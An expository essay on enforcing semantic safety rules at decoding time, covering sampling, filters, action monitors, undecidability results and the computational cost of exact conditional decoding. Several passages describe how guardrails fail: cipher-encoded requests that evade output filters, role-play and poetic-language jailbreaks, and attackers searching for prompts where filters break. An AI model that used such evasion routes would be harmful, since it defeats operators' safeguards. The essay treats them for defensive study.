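# Can semantic safety properties be enforced at decoding time?

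## How a language model chooses tokens and where a safety rule can act

Decoding-time enforcement methods apply a rule to a language model's text while the model is writing it. The model writes one small piece of text at a time. In each decoding step, a program picks the next piece from a list of candidates and their probabilities. A developer who controls this step can remove a candidate or make it less likely before there is finished text to check. Programmers already use such methods to keep model-written code and data in a required format. Rules about meaning, such as requiring that an answer be true or that a story not sexualize anyone, are harder to enforce.

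### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. English text averages roughly one token per word, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Given a prefix, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling means choosing a token at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the process repeats until the model draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

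The textbook's example starts from "So long and thanks for". In a simplified vocabulary of four candidates, "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole output is the product of these probabilities, one per token.

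Developers routinely adjust the token probabilities before sampling. Temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a value below 1 favours the most probable token. Top-p sampling, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes it, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that software offering a temperature of zero usually switches to something like greedy decoding, because 1/T is undefined at zero.

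These settings change token probabilities without regard to what the tokens mean. A decoding-time safety method makes similar changes to enforce a safety rule. If a rule forbids "the" as the next token, the method changes its probability from 0.33 to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.67.

| Next token | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p, p = 0.75 | "the" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
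| all | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.22 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12 |

"Base model" here means the language model before any decoding-time method changes its token probabilities, including whatever safety training it has had. (The textbook uses the term more narrowly, for a model fresh from its first stage of training.)

### Where a rule can act

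A safety rule can first act during training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt asks how to embezzle money, the preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected one begins with faking expense reports. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so any copy of the weights keeps its effect. But it only makes bad continuations less likely. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that a model can leave a non-trivial probability on harmful outputs and still look safe in tests that draw a few samples.

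A rule can also act during decoding. *ChopChop* (2025) sets out the general form of constrained decoding, in which a function checks whether each partial text could still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule, and the decoder keeps only the partial texts that pass. Other methods lower the probability of risky tokens instead of removing them, often using scores from a guide, a learned classifier that estimates whether a partial text will lead to a safe completion.

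An output filter passes or blocks text the model has already produced, without changing the model's token probabilities. As Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predict, Don't React*, an operator using a filter built for finished text must either hold the response until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or show the words as they arrive and risk displaying something the filter would have blocked. Streaming filters check text while the model is writing it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built one that checks each sentence in a hidden buffer while the model writes the next.

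Finally, when software acts on the text, by sending an email or deleting a file, a monitor can inspect each action before it happens. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that this can be the best place for a rule. If the harmful actions form a definite list, and the monitor observes every action and can stop it, the monitor enforces the rule perfectly. This is little help with a lie or a sexualized description, because the harmful act is delivering the text itself, so the monitor must again judge what the text means.

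Wadhwa and colleagues observe that anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter or the decoding rule. A decoding-time guarantee therefore covers a service whose operator controls the decoder, but not downloaded copies of the model.

### Form and meaning

Some rules concern only which characters appear in a text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a ban on ethnic slurs from a fixed list with a ban on instructions for illegal activities. A program can check the first rule by searching for a pattern. It can also check whether a text is valid JSON, a common format for structured data, using only the format's grammar. The ban on instructions for illegal activities concerns a semantic property, which is a property of what a text says or does.

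Guaranteeing the format of a model's output does not make its content safe. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) presents a method that guarantees format, for instance when the model issues commands to other software, and warns that the commands could be "syntactically valid but malicious".

Form is a poor proxy for meaning in content moderation too. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to those already hateful messages, AutoMod removed every one. A word list meant to prevent sexualization would similarly allow a leering description of a colleague in everyday words, and it would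 also block a leaflet on breast cancer.

### What decides whether a text breaks the rule

Enforcing a semantic rule requires a way to sort outputs into permitted and forbidden. A few rules can be written as a formal specification, which is a statement precise enough for a program to check, such as a requirement that a schedule never double-book a room. Most of the rules people care about depend on human judgement. Nobody can consult a person between tokens, so developers instead use a classifier trained on examples labelled by people or, increasingly, by other models.

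Wadhwa and colleagues write that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation has to substitute a checkable procedure, which they call an oracle. For privacy, they count a response as a violation if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. For insecure code, they run 26 text patterns and 38 structural queries. For toxicity, they use a public classifier, Detoxify, with a threshold of 0.5. A response containing someone's home address, or an email address missing from the list, would pass the privacy test. Even if the mathematics built on these oracles is correct, its conclusions apply only to what the oracles check.

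Classifiers err in both directions, and some of their errors are systematic. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, among the tweets a classifier scored as most hateful, the largest group of mistakes was crude or aggressive language aimed at no protected group. Many of the other mistakes were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. A decoding method steered by such a classifier would suppress those texts too, and would do so more reliably the better it enforced the classifier's labels. For some semantic properties, improving the classifier cannot eliminate every error, because no algorithm can decide every case.

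Any guarantee about meaning thus depends on whether the decoder follows the verdicts it receives and whether those verdicts match the rule people had in mind. Proofs about decoding usually address only the first condition.

### Sound, permissive and exact

Amer and colleagues define three properties of an enforcer. It is sound if it stops every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness and permissiveness are each trivial to achieve alone. If a model has 1,000 possible outputs and 50 are forbidden, blocking all 1,000 is sound and passing all 1,000 is permissive. Exactness is harder because the enforcer must stop the 50 and pass the other 950.

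Computer security researchers encountered this trade-off decades ago. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) observed that an enforcer can always prevent every violation by applying a stricter rule than the one intended, but this also bans acceptable behaviour and, in the extreme, bans everything. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) reports that later work used "soundness" and "transparency" to judge edit automata, which are enforcers that can insert or suppress a system's actions. Transparency is close to what "permissive" means here.

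A false intervention is a change to an output that would have been safe without it. Amer and colleagues argue that the safety assessment should also include over-blocking, which can be more than an inconvenience because a blocked text may be the warning or remedy that somebody needed.

A decoding method shapes a text instead of judging a finished one, so the definitions need a small adjustment. The method is sound if it never completes a forbidden output, and permissive if it can still produce every permitted output that the base model could have written. A permissive method might still make most of the 950 permitted outputs extremely rare. A stricter standard requires the exact conditional distribution, in which the permitted outputs keep their original probabilities relative to one another.

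### Violations that later text cannot undo

A filter on finished text can use the whole text, while a decoder must commit to each token based only on the prefix. How much this difference matters depends on the rule.

Later text can correct some violations of a safety rule but not others. If a model with access to a customer database writes out a customer's password, nothing it writes afterwards can undo the disclosure. But a model that writes the false sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" may continue with "This is a popular claim, but it is wrong." The complete text is not misleading, although one of its prefixes is false.

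The ban on disclosing the password is a prefix-determined property. More exactly, a rule has this character if every forbidden output contains a prefix, short of the end-of-text token, after which every possible continuation is forbidden too. The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport on proving programs correct. Building on Lamport's work, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined a "safety property" of a running program as one whose violation consists of some bad event that is irremediable and happens at an identifiable point. (The phrase is a technical one, and plenty of things that people would want from a safe model fall outside it.)

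Prefix-determined rules are easy to enforce and take little computation to check. Wadhwa and colleagues describe a toy model that answers a request to list files with a computer command. An answer breaks the rule if it contains "rm", which deletes files, or "chmod", which changes their permissions. The probability that the first token is "rm" is 0.12, and for "chmod" it is 0.05. Once either appears, the answer breaks the rule whatever follows, so the probability of a violation is at least 0.17, and exploring longer continuations cannot lower that bound.

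If a decoder blocks the quoted falsehood at the end of the first sentence, it also blocks the refutation that would have followed, which is a false intervention. If it allows the sentence, the model may end the text there or reach its length limit before the refutation. Schneider proved that a monitor relying only on the steps so far must forbid a bad prefix even when a longer run would have been acceptable, because the program might stop at that prefix. His argument assumes that the run can end at any moment. A decoder can partly control when the text ends, because ending it is itself a token, which the decoder can withhold until a refutation has appeared. To do this, the decoder must be able to recognise a refutation, which again depends on meaning.

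Kavumba and colleagues instead forecast harm, training a streaming filter to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are. To produce the training score for each prefix, they have four language models write four continuations each, grade the 16 results with an existing classifier and average the grades. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing forbidden yet, but it scores high if most of its continuations are harmful. Because the forecast is a probability, a prefix with a high score may still have a harmless continuation.

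A response may become recognizably unsafe only after several sentences. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a filter on a test set of responses that include written reasoning. It flagged 19% of the unsafe responses from the first sentence alone and 89% within six sentences. Classifiers can also make mistakes when they have the full text. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues that they are prone to label a text harmful when it quotes hate speech or misinformation in order to oppose it.

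### What would count as a yes

Whether decoding can enforce a semantic property depends on how strong an assurance "enforce" implies.

The strongest guarantee is that, under stated assumptions, the method never completes a forbidden output, whatever the prompt. A weaker guarantee is a proved limit on the failure rate, for example that at most one output in a thousand breaks the rule on prompts drawn from a specified population. This proved limit is called a certificate, and it may hold only with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Amer and colleagues recommend writing requirements about meaning in this form, as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. The requirement needs to specify the adversary because someone looking for failures will not draw prompts at random.

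The weakest claim is a measured improvement, in which forbidden outputs became rarer in an experiment. This can be very useful in practice, but it describes only the prompts tested. For example, the same filter from Yu and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe responses on one benchmark and 15.2% on another.

A decoder that outputs nothing would satisfy most prohibitions with certainty. So anyone who claims that semantic safety properties can be enforced at decoding time, however strong the claim, also has to state how much permitted text the decoder can still produce, and who or what decided that it was permitted.

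## Which semantic properties an algorithm can check at all

Mathematicians have proved that no program can separate forbidden outputs from permitted ones without error for certain rules about meaning, however powerful the computer. The proofs concern precisely defined rules, such as a ban on false statements of arithmetic. It is less clear whether they cover the rules a chatbot operator wants, and they mostly do not cover a rule against sexualizing people.

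### Decidable questions and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about texts is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every text and always finishes. Whether a text contains the word "chmod" is decidable, because the search reaches the end of the text and stops.

The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop in the next minute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer the question for every program. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that it gets wrong. The program would apply the algorithm to its own code and do the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever".

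In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide a property of what programs do, unless every program has the property or none does. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send an email. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P with its outside effects switched off and then sends an email. The new program sends an email if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so an algorithm can still easily check whether the word "email" appears in the code.

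For some undecidable questions, an algorithm can confirm every yes but not every no. Running a program can confirm that it sends an email, but no amount of running can confirm that it never will. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

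A set of texts is listable if an algorithm can print its members one after another, so that each eventually appears. The programs that send an email are listable because an algorithm can run all programs side by side and print each one when it sends an email. The programs that never send an email are not listable.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues apply these ideas to language models. Their "guard" is an output filter, which may itself be a language model, that takes both the prompt and the output as input and always returns a verdict. They prove that if the model being filtered can emit every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

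If an algorithm decides the rule, it can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden. They run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible sequence of random choices, until it emits that text. The search always ends because the model can emit every text. They then give the guard the text and the prompt that produced it, and the guard's answer is correct because the guard is exact. This procedure decides the rule, so an undecidable rule has no exact guard.

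If a rule is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable rule. A sound guard never passes a forbidden text, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. For any guard that decides partly at random, there is still some output that it has at least a 50% chance of misjudging.

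The assumption that the model can emit every text is strong. Ordinary sampling without a length limit comes close to satisfying it, since every token keeps some probability, but top-p sampling and greedy decoding do not. However, the impossibility result still holds if the model can emit only the texts that encode the halting problem, such as the email-sending programs above.

### From banned phrases to instructions

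A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, even if it takes a little context into account, for instance by allowing a word only when a particular second word immediately follows it.

Truth is harder to check, even in arithmetic. Suppose a rule forbids every false statement about the whole numbers and permits every true one, and the statements may use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no algorithm can list the true statements. No algorithm can list the false ones either, because a statement is false exactly when its negation is true. The rule is therefore undecidable. The difficulty comes from statements about all numbers. A calculator can check "17 × 23 = 391", and an algorithm exists for all statements that use only addition, so the theorem does not prevent a program from checking the sums in a homework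 answer. The theorem also does not apply to claims about the world, such as the one about the Great Wall and the Moon, where the difficulty is finding out the facts.

For programs written by a model, Rice's theorem applies almost directly. Glukhov and colleagues used it to argue that no filter can reliably tell whether the program in a model's output is permissible. The classical theorem covers properties of a program's results, such as which inputs it accepts. But a program can delete a disk and never return a result, so Amer and colleagues prove a version for the sequence of actions a program performs. In *Position*, a revision of their earlier paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) conclude more broadly that whether to censor text based on its meaning is undecidable in general. Rice's theorem supports this only for text that describes a program.

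The safe programs that a sound guard blocks can be short. For any sound method of certifying programs as safe, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that the method cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound method can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. For four simple certifying methods, with code of 64 to 409 characters, the construction added fewer than 950 characters.

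Few people would need a program like that. A sound checker can reject infinitely many safe programs and still be useful, as long as it accepts the ones people need. Pérez-Acle's example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe.

A text can also do harm through whoever acts on it. Amer and colleagues model this with an idealized recipient who follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. A message to this recipient is in effect a program, so no algorithm can decide which messages lead to a harmful action. The result would apply to a person only if that person executed encoded programs faithfully and without limit, whereas real readers tire, misunderstand and refuse. Amer and colleagues state that it is not a theorem about persuasion.

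### Generators that emit only permitted text

The base model and a decoding method together form a new generator, which would ideally be able to emit every permitted text and no others. Amer and colleagues prove that when the permitted texts are not listable, every generator that emits only permitted texts misses infinitely many of them.

The argument resembles the one about corrections. An algorithm can list everything a generator might emit by running it on every prompt with every sequence of random choices. Suppose a generator emitted only permitted texts and missed just ten of them. Adding those ten to the list would produce a complete list of the permitted texts, which by assumption no algorithm can produce.

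The true statements of arithmetic are not listable, and neither are the programs that never perform a harmful action or the messages that are harmless to the idealized recipient. For each of these sets, a sound decoder must exclude infinitely many permitted texts, whatever guide or search method it uses. The proof does not depend on how the generator works, so the same limit applies to a model trained to be safe.

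A generator can sometimes succeed where a guard cannot. Suppose the rule permits only programs that eventually stop. No exact guard exists, because it would solve the halting problem. But a decoder could have the model draft many programs, run them side by side and release the first one to finish. It would never release a program that runs forever, and it could release any program that the model might write and that stops. (Fast programs would come out more often than the base model's probabilities warrant, so the result is not the exact conditional distribution.)

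The following table shows which combinations are possible for a model with no limit on output length.

| Rule | Exact guard | Generator that can emit all permitted texts and no others |
|---|---|---|
| No banned phrases | Possible | Possible |
| Only programs that eventually stop | Impossible | Possible |
| No false statements of arithmetic | Impossible | Impossible |
| No programs that perform a harmful action | Impossible | Impossible |
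| No messages that lead the idealized recipient to a harmful action | Impossible | Impossible |

### Length limits and average error

Every deployed model has a limit on output length, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000, there are 10^5000 full-length outputs. Because this number is finite, a table of the correct verdict for every output exists mathematically, and a guard that used it would be exact. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to systems with bounded text and memory.

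Although the table exists, Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable rule no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the matching guard. Limiting the length of a program's text also does not limit its behaviour when run. The Goldbach program fits in a few lines but may run forever. A limit on running time does make the behaviour of programs decidable, because a checker can run each program until time is up. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes use nearly the whole limit.

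The theorems also don't depend on how often each text occurs. If a finite collection of texts makes up 99.9% of what a model writes in ordinary use, a guard that gives the correct verdict on each of these texts and blocks everything else is sound and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that such a guard exists for every rule, even an undecidable one, and for any target rate above zero. So undecidability does not imply a minimum error rate. Again, no single algorithm can construct these guards for every collection of texts.

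The share of programs that are hard cases depends heavily on how one counts. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* shows that, in one standard model of computation, a fast algorithm solves the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100% as programs grow. Most random programs in this model either stop or run off the end of their memory tape within a few steps. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, criticizes such results using an invented language, SpaciousC++, in which any program that does not begin with enough spaces stops at once. Almost every SpaciousC++ program is therefore easy to judge, but we learn nothing from this about the interesting ones. For some other languages, in which a program can carry a block of raw data, the share of hard cases stays above a fixed positive level for every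 tester once programs are large enough.

Pérez-Acle measured error on 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule almost immediately. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each program for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and running it for 16 steps missed 2.9%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. The Goldbach program still passes the same test when it is run for a million steps.

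Text from a language model is not a random program, so these figures can't be used to predict how often a chatbot's guard will err. That error rate has to be measured on realistic outputs.

### Rules about actions

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. The simplest case is a monitor that stops every action on a fixed list. If no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a rule, then no monitor can exactly enforce that rule at the moment of delivery.

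Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a closely related theorem for AI agents that send email and move money. A gate that checks each action before it happens, and cannot undo it, can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is prefix-determined and an algorithm can recognise the sequences of actions that are still acceptable. A decoder that cannot retract a token is much like this gate.

One of Ray's examples is a cap on the amount an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day, which requires only a running total. Another is a ban on emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. To apply this ban, the gate must rely on a fallible classifier to detect personal information. Ray's theorem assumes that such classifications are given and correct.

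### Whether "non-sexualizing" defines a set of texts

All these theorems assume that the set of forbidden texts or actions is given. As Amer and colleagues note, a rule defines such a set only once someone specifies it, and the specification determines whether the rule can be enforced exactly.

The rule "Do not sexualize anyone" does not yet define a set. A sentence about a woman's breasts may be proper in a letter from her doctor but violate the rule in a message about a colleague, so the set would have to consist of whole conversations. Some cases depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the person described is real or how old she is. Readers also disagree about which compliments and love scenes violate the rule.

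An operator could simply forbid every text that a chosen classifier scores above 0.5. This rule is decidable because the classifier always returns a score, and the classifier is an exact guard for it. But this exactness has very little value, because the rule includes every mistake the classifier makes.

The operator could instead define the rule by human judgement, forbidding a text if most members of a review panel, given ten minutes to read it, would call it sexualizing. To prove that this rule is undecidable, someone would have to encode the halting problem in it, perhaps through stories whose sexual content depends on the result of an arbitrarily long computation. Reviewers with ten minutes would not carry out that computation. They are more like a program with a time limit, whose behaviour an algorithm can decide. If the reviewers' verdicts change from one day to the next, the rule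 does not define a fixed set of texts for an algorithm to decide.

A filter for sexual content thus fails because it is hard to predict what people would say about a text, not because the problem is undecidable. Filters can get better at this prediction in a way that is not possible for the halting problem.

One claimed limit would cover any rule. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's theorem to argue that some prompts will always evade any finite set of guardrails. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented this in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that conventional security models can never make AI completely unassailable.

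The proof does not support a claim this strong. It shows that, for a certain forbidden prompt, one cannot prove that every program that outputs it is longer than some number of bits. That statement is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block the prompt without proving it. For example, an operator might block every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for most of them the statement about program length is unprovable, yet a text search catches every one. The operator is more worried about requests for a bomb that don't use the word. Vassilev lists several tricks of this kind, including poetic language and role-play. They are good evidence about existing filters, but the theorem does not depend on them.

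### Text that only the recipient can decode

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does apply to outputs of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to explain, in a cipher, how to commit tax fraud. A filter can't distinguish the answer from nonsense, but the user can decode it. They conclude that an encoded version of a forbidden text should also be forbidden if the recipient knows how to decode it.

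From this they derive an all-or-nothing theorem, under which a rule that forbids even one text must forbid every text. The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the filter does not know which transformations the user can reverse. Suppose the rule forbids some text but permits "The weather is lovely today". Some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the sentence about the weather. The user may know how to reverse it, so the filter must forbid that sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

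Amer and colleagues explain that this result is compatible with the finding that an exact guard always exists for outputs of limited length, because the two results concern different rules. Their own rule is a fixed set of texts, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues, whether a text is allowed depends on what its recipient can decode.

The assumption about the model's abilities is reasonable. It was already plausible in 2023 for models that could run code. Glukhov and colleagues later conversed with GPT-4 Turbo in cipher, and it gave unsafe answers that other models did not recognise as harmful.

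The assumption about the recipient is more doubtful, because the proof allows any transformation. The simplest one that turns the forbidden text into the sentence about the weather swaps the two and leaves all other texts unchanged. But a user who can reverse this swap learns nothing from the model, because the instructions for the swap already contain the forbidden text. To learn something new, the user needs a general method that works on texts they have not seen, such as shifting every letter by three places. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would have to rely on such methods. The output of a simple cipher seldom looks like a remark about the weather, so a filter that blocks unreadable text would stop many of these attacks. It would also block harmless ciphers and encoded data, but that is less drastic than having to forbid everything.

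The theorem also assumes a filter that sees only the output, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to methods that look at the user's input as well. A guide used during decoding can see the input, because the prefix includes the prompt. If the prompt contains the instruction "shift every letter by three places", the guide has the information it needs to decode the answer, though whether it would do so depends on its training. Seeing the prompt may not be enough if it describes the cipher as a complicated program, or refers to a key that the user and the model share from somewhere else.

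The argument matters more for rules that users want to evade. Someone who wants a sexualized story about a classmate has good reason to ask for it in encoded form and decode it afterwards. A rule against false answers gives users less reason to do this, because people who ask factual questions usually want true answers and gain nothing by hiding false ones from the filter.

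## What it costs to enforce a property token by token

Even when an algorithm can decide whether a finished text breaks a rule, a decoder has to choose tokens before the text is finished. Choosing them without distorting the model's output requires the probability that each option will lead to a safe text. Computing this probability exactly can be infeasible, even for very simple rules. An operator can avoid the computation by discarding unsafe drafts and starting again, which takes time, or by estimating the probability, which gives up part of the guarantee.

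### The ideal decoder

Suppose a check labels every finished output safe or unsafe. The target is the exact conditional distribution, which divides the base model's probability for each safe output by its total probability for all safe outputs. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that no other distribution over safe outputs is closer to the base model's in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

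To produce this distribution one token at a time, a decoder needs the safety value V, the probability that the base model, continuing from a given prefix, ends in a safe output. The probability that the model writes a certain token next and then ends safely is P(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token). The probability that it ends safely by any route is V(prefix). Dividing the first by the second gives the ideal decoder:

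P(token | prefix, safe) = P(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

When we multiply these probabilities along a whole output, each V in a numerator cancels the same V in the next denominator. This leaves the base model's probability for the output, times V(finished output), divided by V(prompt). V(finished output) is 1 if the output is safe and 0 if it is not, so the result is exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the output being safe.

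For example, a model might start with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and then write one more token. The output is safe 10% of the time after A and 90% after B. At the start, V is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The ideal decoder therefore gives A a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9.

A simpler decoder lets the model choose the first token freely and then blocks any final token that would make the output unsafe. This leaves A at 0.5.

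| Output | Base model | Exact conditional distribution | Unsafe final tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A, safe | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Starts with A, unsafe | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with B, safe | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Starts with B, unsafe | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Both decoders are sound and can still produce every safe output. But the simpler one makes outputs that start with A five times as common as they should be.

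Kim and colleagues describe how this happens in real text when a decoder bans the word "malaria". The opening "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" is likely to lead to the banned word, so the ideal decoder would write that opening less often. A decoder that blocks the word only when it is about to write it produces the opening as often as before, then has to finish the sentence some other way. Similarly, a decoder that blocks sexual descriptions only as they are about to begin would keep writing the scenes that lead up to them.

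The distortion can make outputs worse as well as unusual. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model translate questions into database queries. When the decoder only blocked ungrammatical tokens, 52.5% of the queries returned the right result, compared with about 58% when the queries were sampled from the exact conditional distribution.

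### Generating, checking and resampling

An operator can sample from the exact conditional distribution without computing V. The model writes a complete draft, and if the check rejects it, the model starts again from the prompt until a draft is accepted.

In each round, the chance of drafting and accepting a particular safe output equals its base-model probability, so the safe outputs keep their relative proportions. In the example, a draft has a 0.05 chance of being safe and starting with A, and a 0.45 chance of being safe and starting with B. The chance that the first accepted draft starts with A is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1, which is the base model's probability of starting with A given that the output is safe.

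The expected number of drafts is 1 / V(prompt), which is 2 in the example. If only 1% of outputs are safe, the expected number is 100. An operator who wants a 99% chance of getting at least one safe draft must then allow for 459 drafts. Kim and colleagues tested a rule that a 30-token text must contain the word "amazing". The base model satisfied it 0.23% of the time, so plain resampling took about 435 drafts per accepted text.

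On most prompts, a safety rule would take much less computation than this. If 99% of the outputs for a prompt are safe, resampling takes 1.01 drafts on average. The extra computation becomes serious on prompts where most of the base model's outputs are unsafe, and attackers look for these prompts. The operator can limit the number of drafts and return a refusal when none passes, which keeps the method sound. With a limit of ten drafts and 1% safe outputs, the system would refuse about 90% of the time. The user also has to wait for the check, as with any filter on finished text.

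Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the check. Errors in the check matter more when safe outputs are rare. Suppose a classifier accepts every safe output and 1% of unsafe ones. On an ordinary prompt, where 99% of outputs are safe, about one returned output in 10,000 is unsafe. On a prompt where only 1% of outputs are safe, the classifier accepts that 1% correctly and another 0.99% by mistake, so about half of the returned outputs are unsafe. An ideal decoder built on the same classifier would have the same failure rate, because it would produce the same distribution.

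### Why the safety value is hard to compute

The ideal decoder discards no drafts, but it needs V at every step. Adding up the probabilities of all safe continuations is impractical for all but very short texts, so the decoder would need a faster method. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing V exactly is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has a fast algorithm for such counting, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

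The proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables, such as "(x1 or x2) and not x3". Pachet and Roy construct a model whose first m tokens are random 0s and 1s, one for each variable. The model then checks whether these values make the formula true, and ends the text immediately if they do or after one more token if they don't. Each next-token probability is quick to compute because checking one set of values is easy.

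Suppose the rule is that a text must have exactly m tokens before the end marker, and that their values must make the formula true. In the example, 3 of the 8 possible sets of values do so (100, 010 and 110), so V at the start is 3/8. For any formula, V at the start multiplied by 2^m is the number of solutions, so anyone who could compute V quickly could also count the solutions quickly.

The rule in this proof concerns only length, which a program can check by counting tokens. The difficulty comes from the model, whose next token may depend on the whole prefix in a complicated way.

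Pachet and Roy contrast this with conditions that are easy to impose. If the text must begin with certain words, the decoder starts from those words and samples as usual. Conditions on the whole text, such as an exact syllable count or a rhyme at the end, are hard because each token affects whether the finished text can meet them. They become easy if the model has a small memory. In a Markov model, where each token depends only on the one before, V depends only on the current token and the number of tokens left. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, V fits in a table of 100 million values, which a program can fill in by working backwards from the end.

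Some methods therefore calculate V with a simpler model instead of the language model, usually a hidden Markov model. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that hidden Markov models often respond too little to the prefix, which makes their predictions about the rest of the text less accurate.

A prefix-determined rule, such as the ban on "malaria", can fall on either side of Pachet and Roy's distinction, depending on whether the decoder must also produce the exact conditional distribution. A decoder can enforce the ban soundly with almost no extra computation by blocking the word. To produce the exact distribution, it would also have to know how likely each earlier prefix is to lead to the word.

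For some rules, even combining soundness with permissiveness is too hard. Kim and colleagues consider a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that permits only correct solutions. A decoder that can produce every permitted text and no others must never write a puzzle that has no solution. Anyone could then tell from its token probabilities whether a puzzle is solvable, since only solvable puzzles would have a probability above zero. If P ≠ NP, no generator with quickly computable token probabilities can be both sound and permissive for this rule, and training the model differently does not help. Resampling still works because proposed solutions are easy to check, but it may take very many drafts.

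The number of calls to the model can also be a limit. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that for some tasks with strings of D bits, any algorithm that cannot check partial outputs needs at least 2^(D−1) queries to the model on average, which is more than a billion for 31 bits. The constraint in such a task can be as simple as requiring an even number of 1s. The algorithm can only find out how the model behaves on long strings by trying them.

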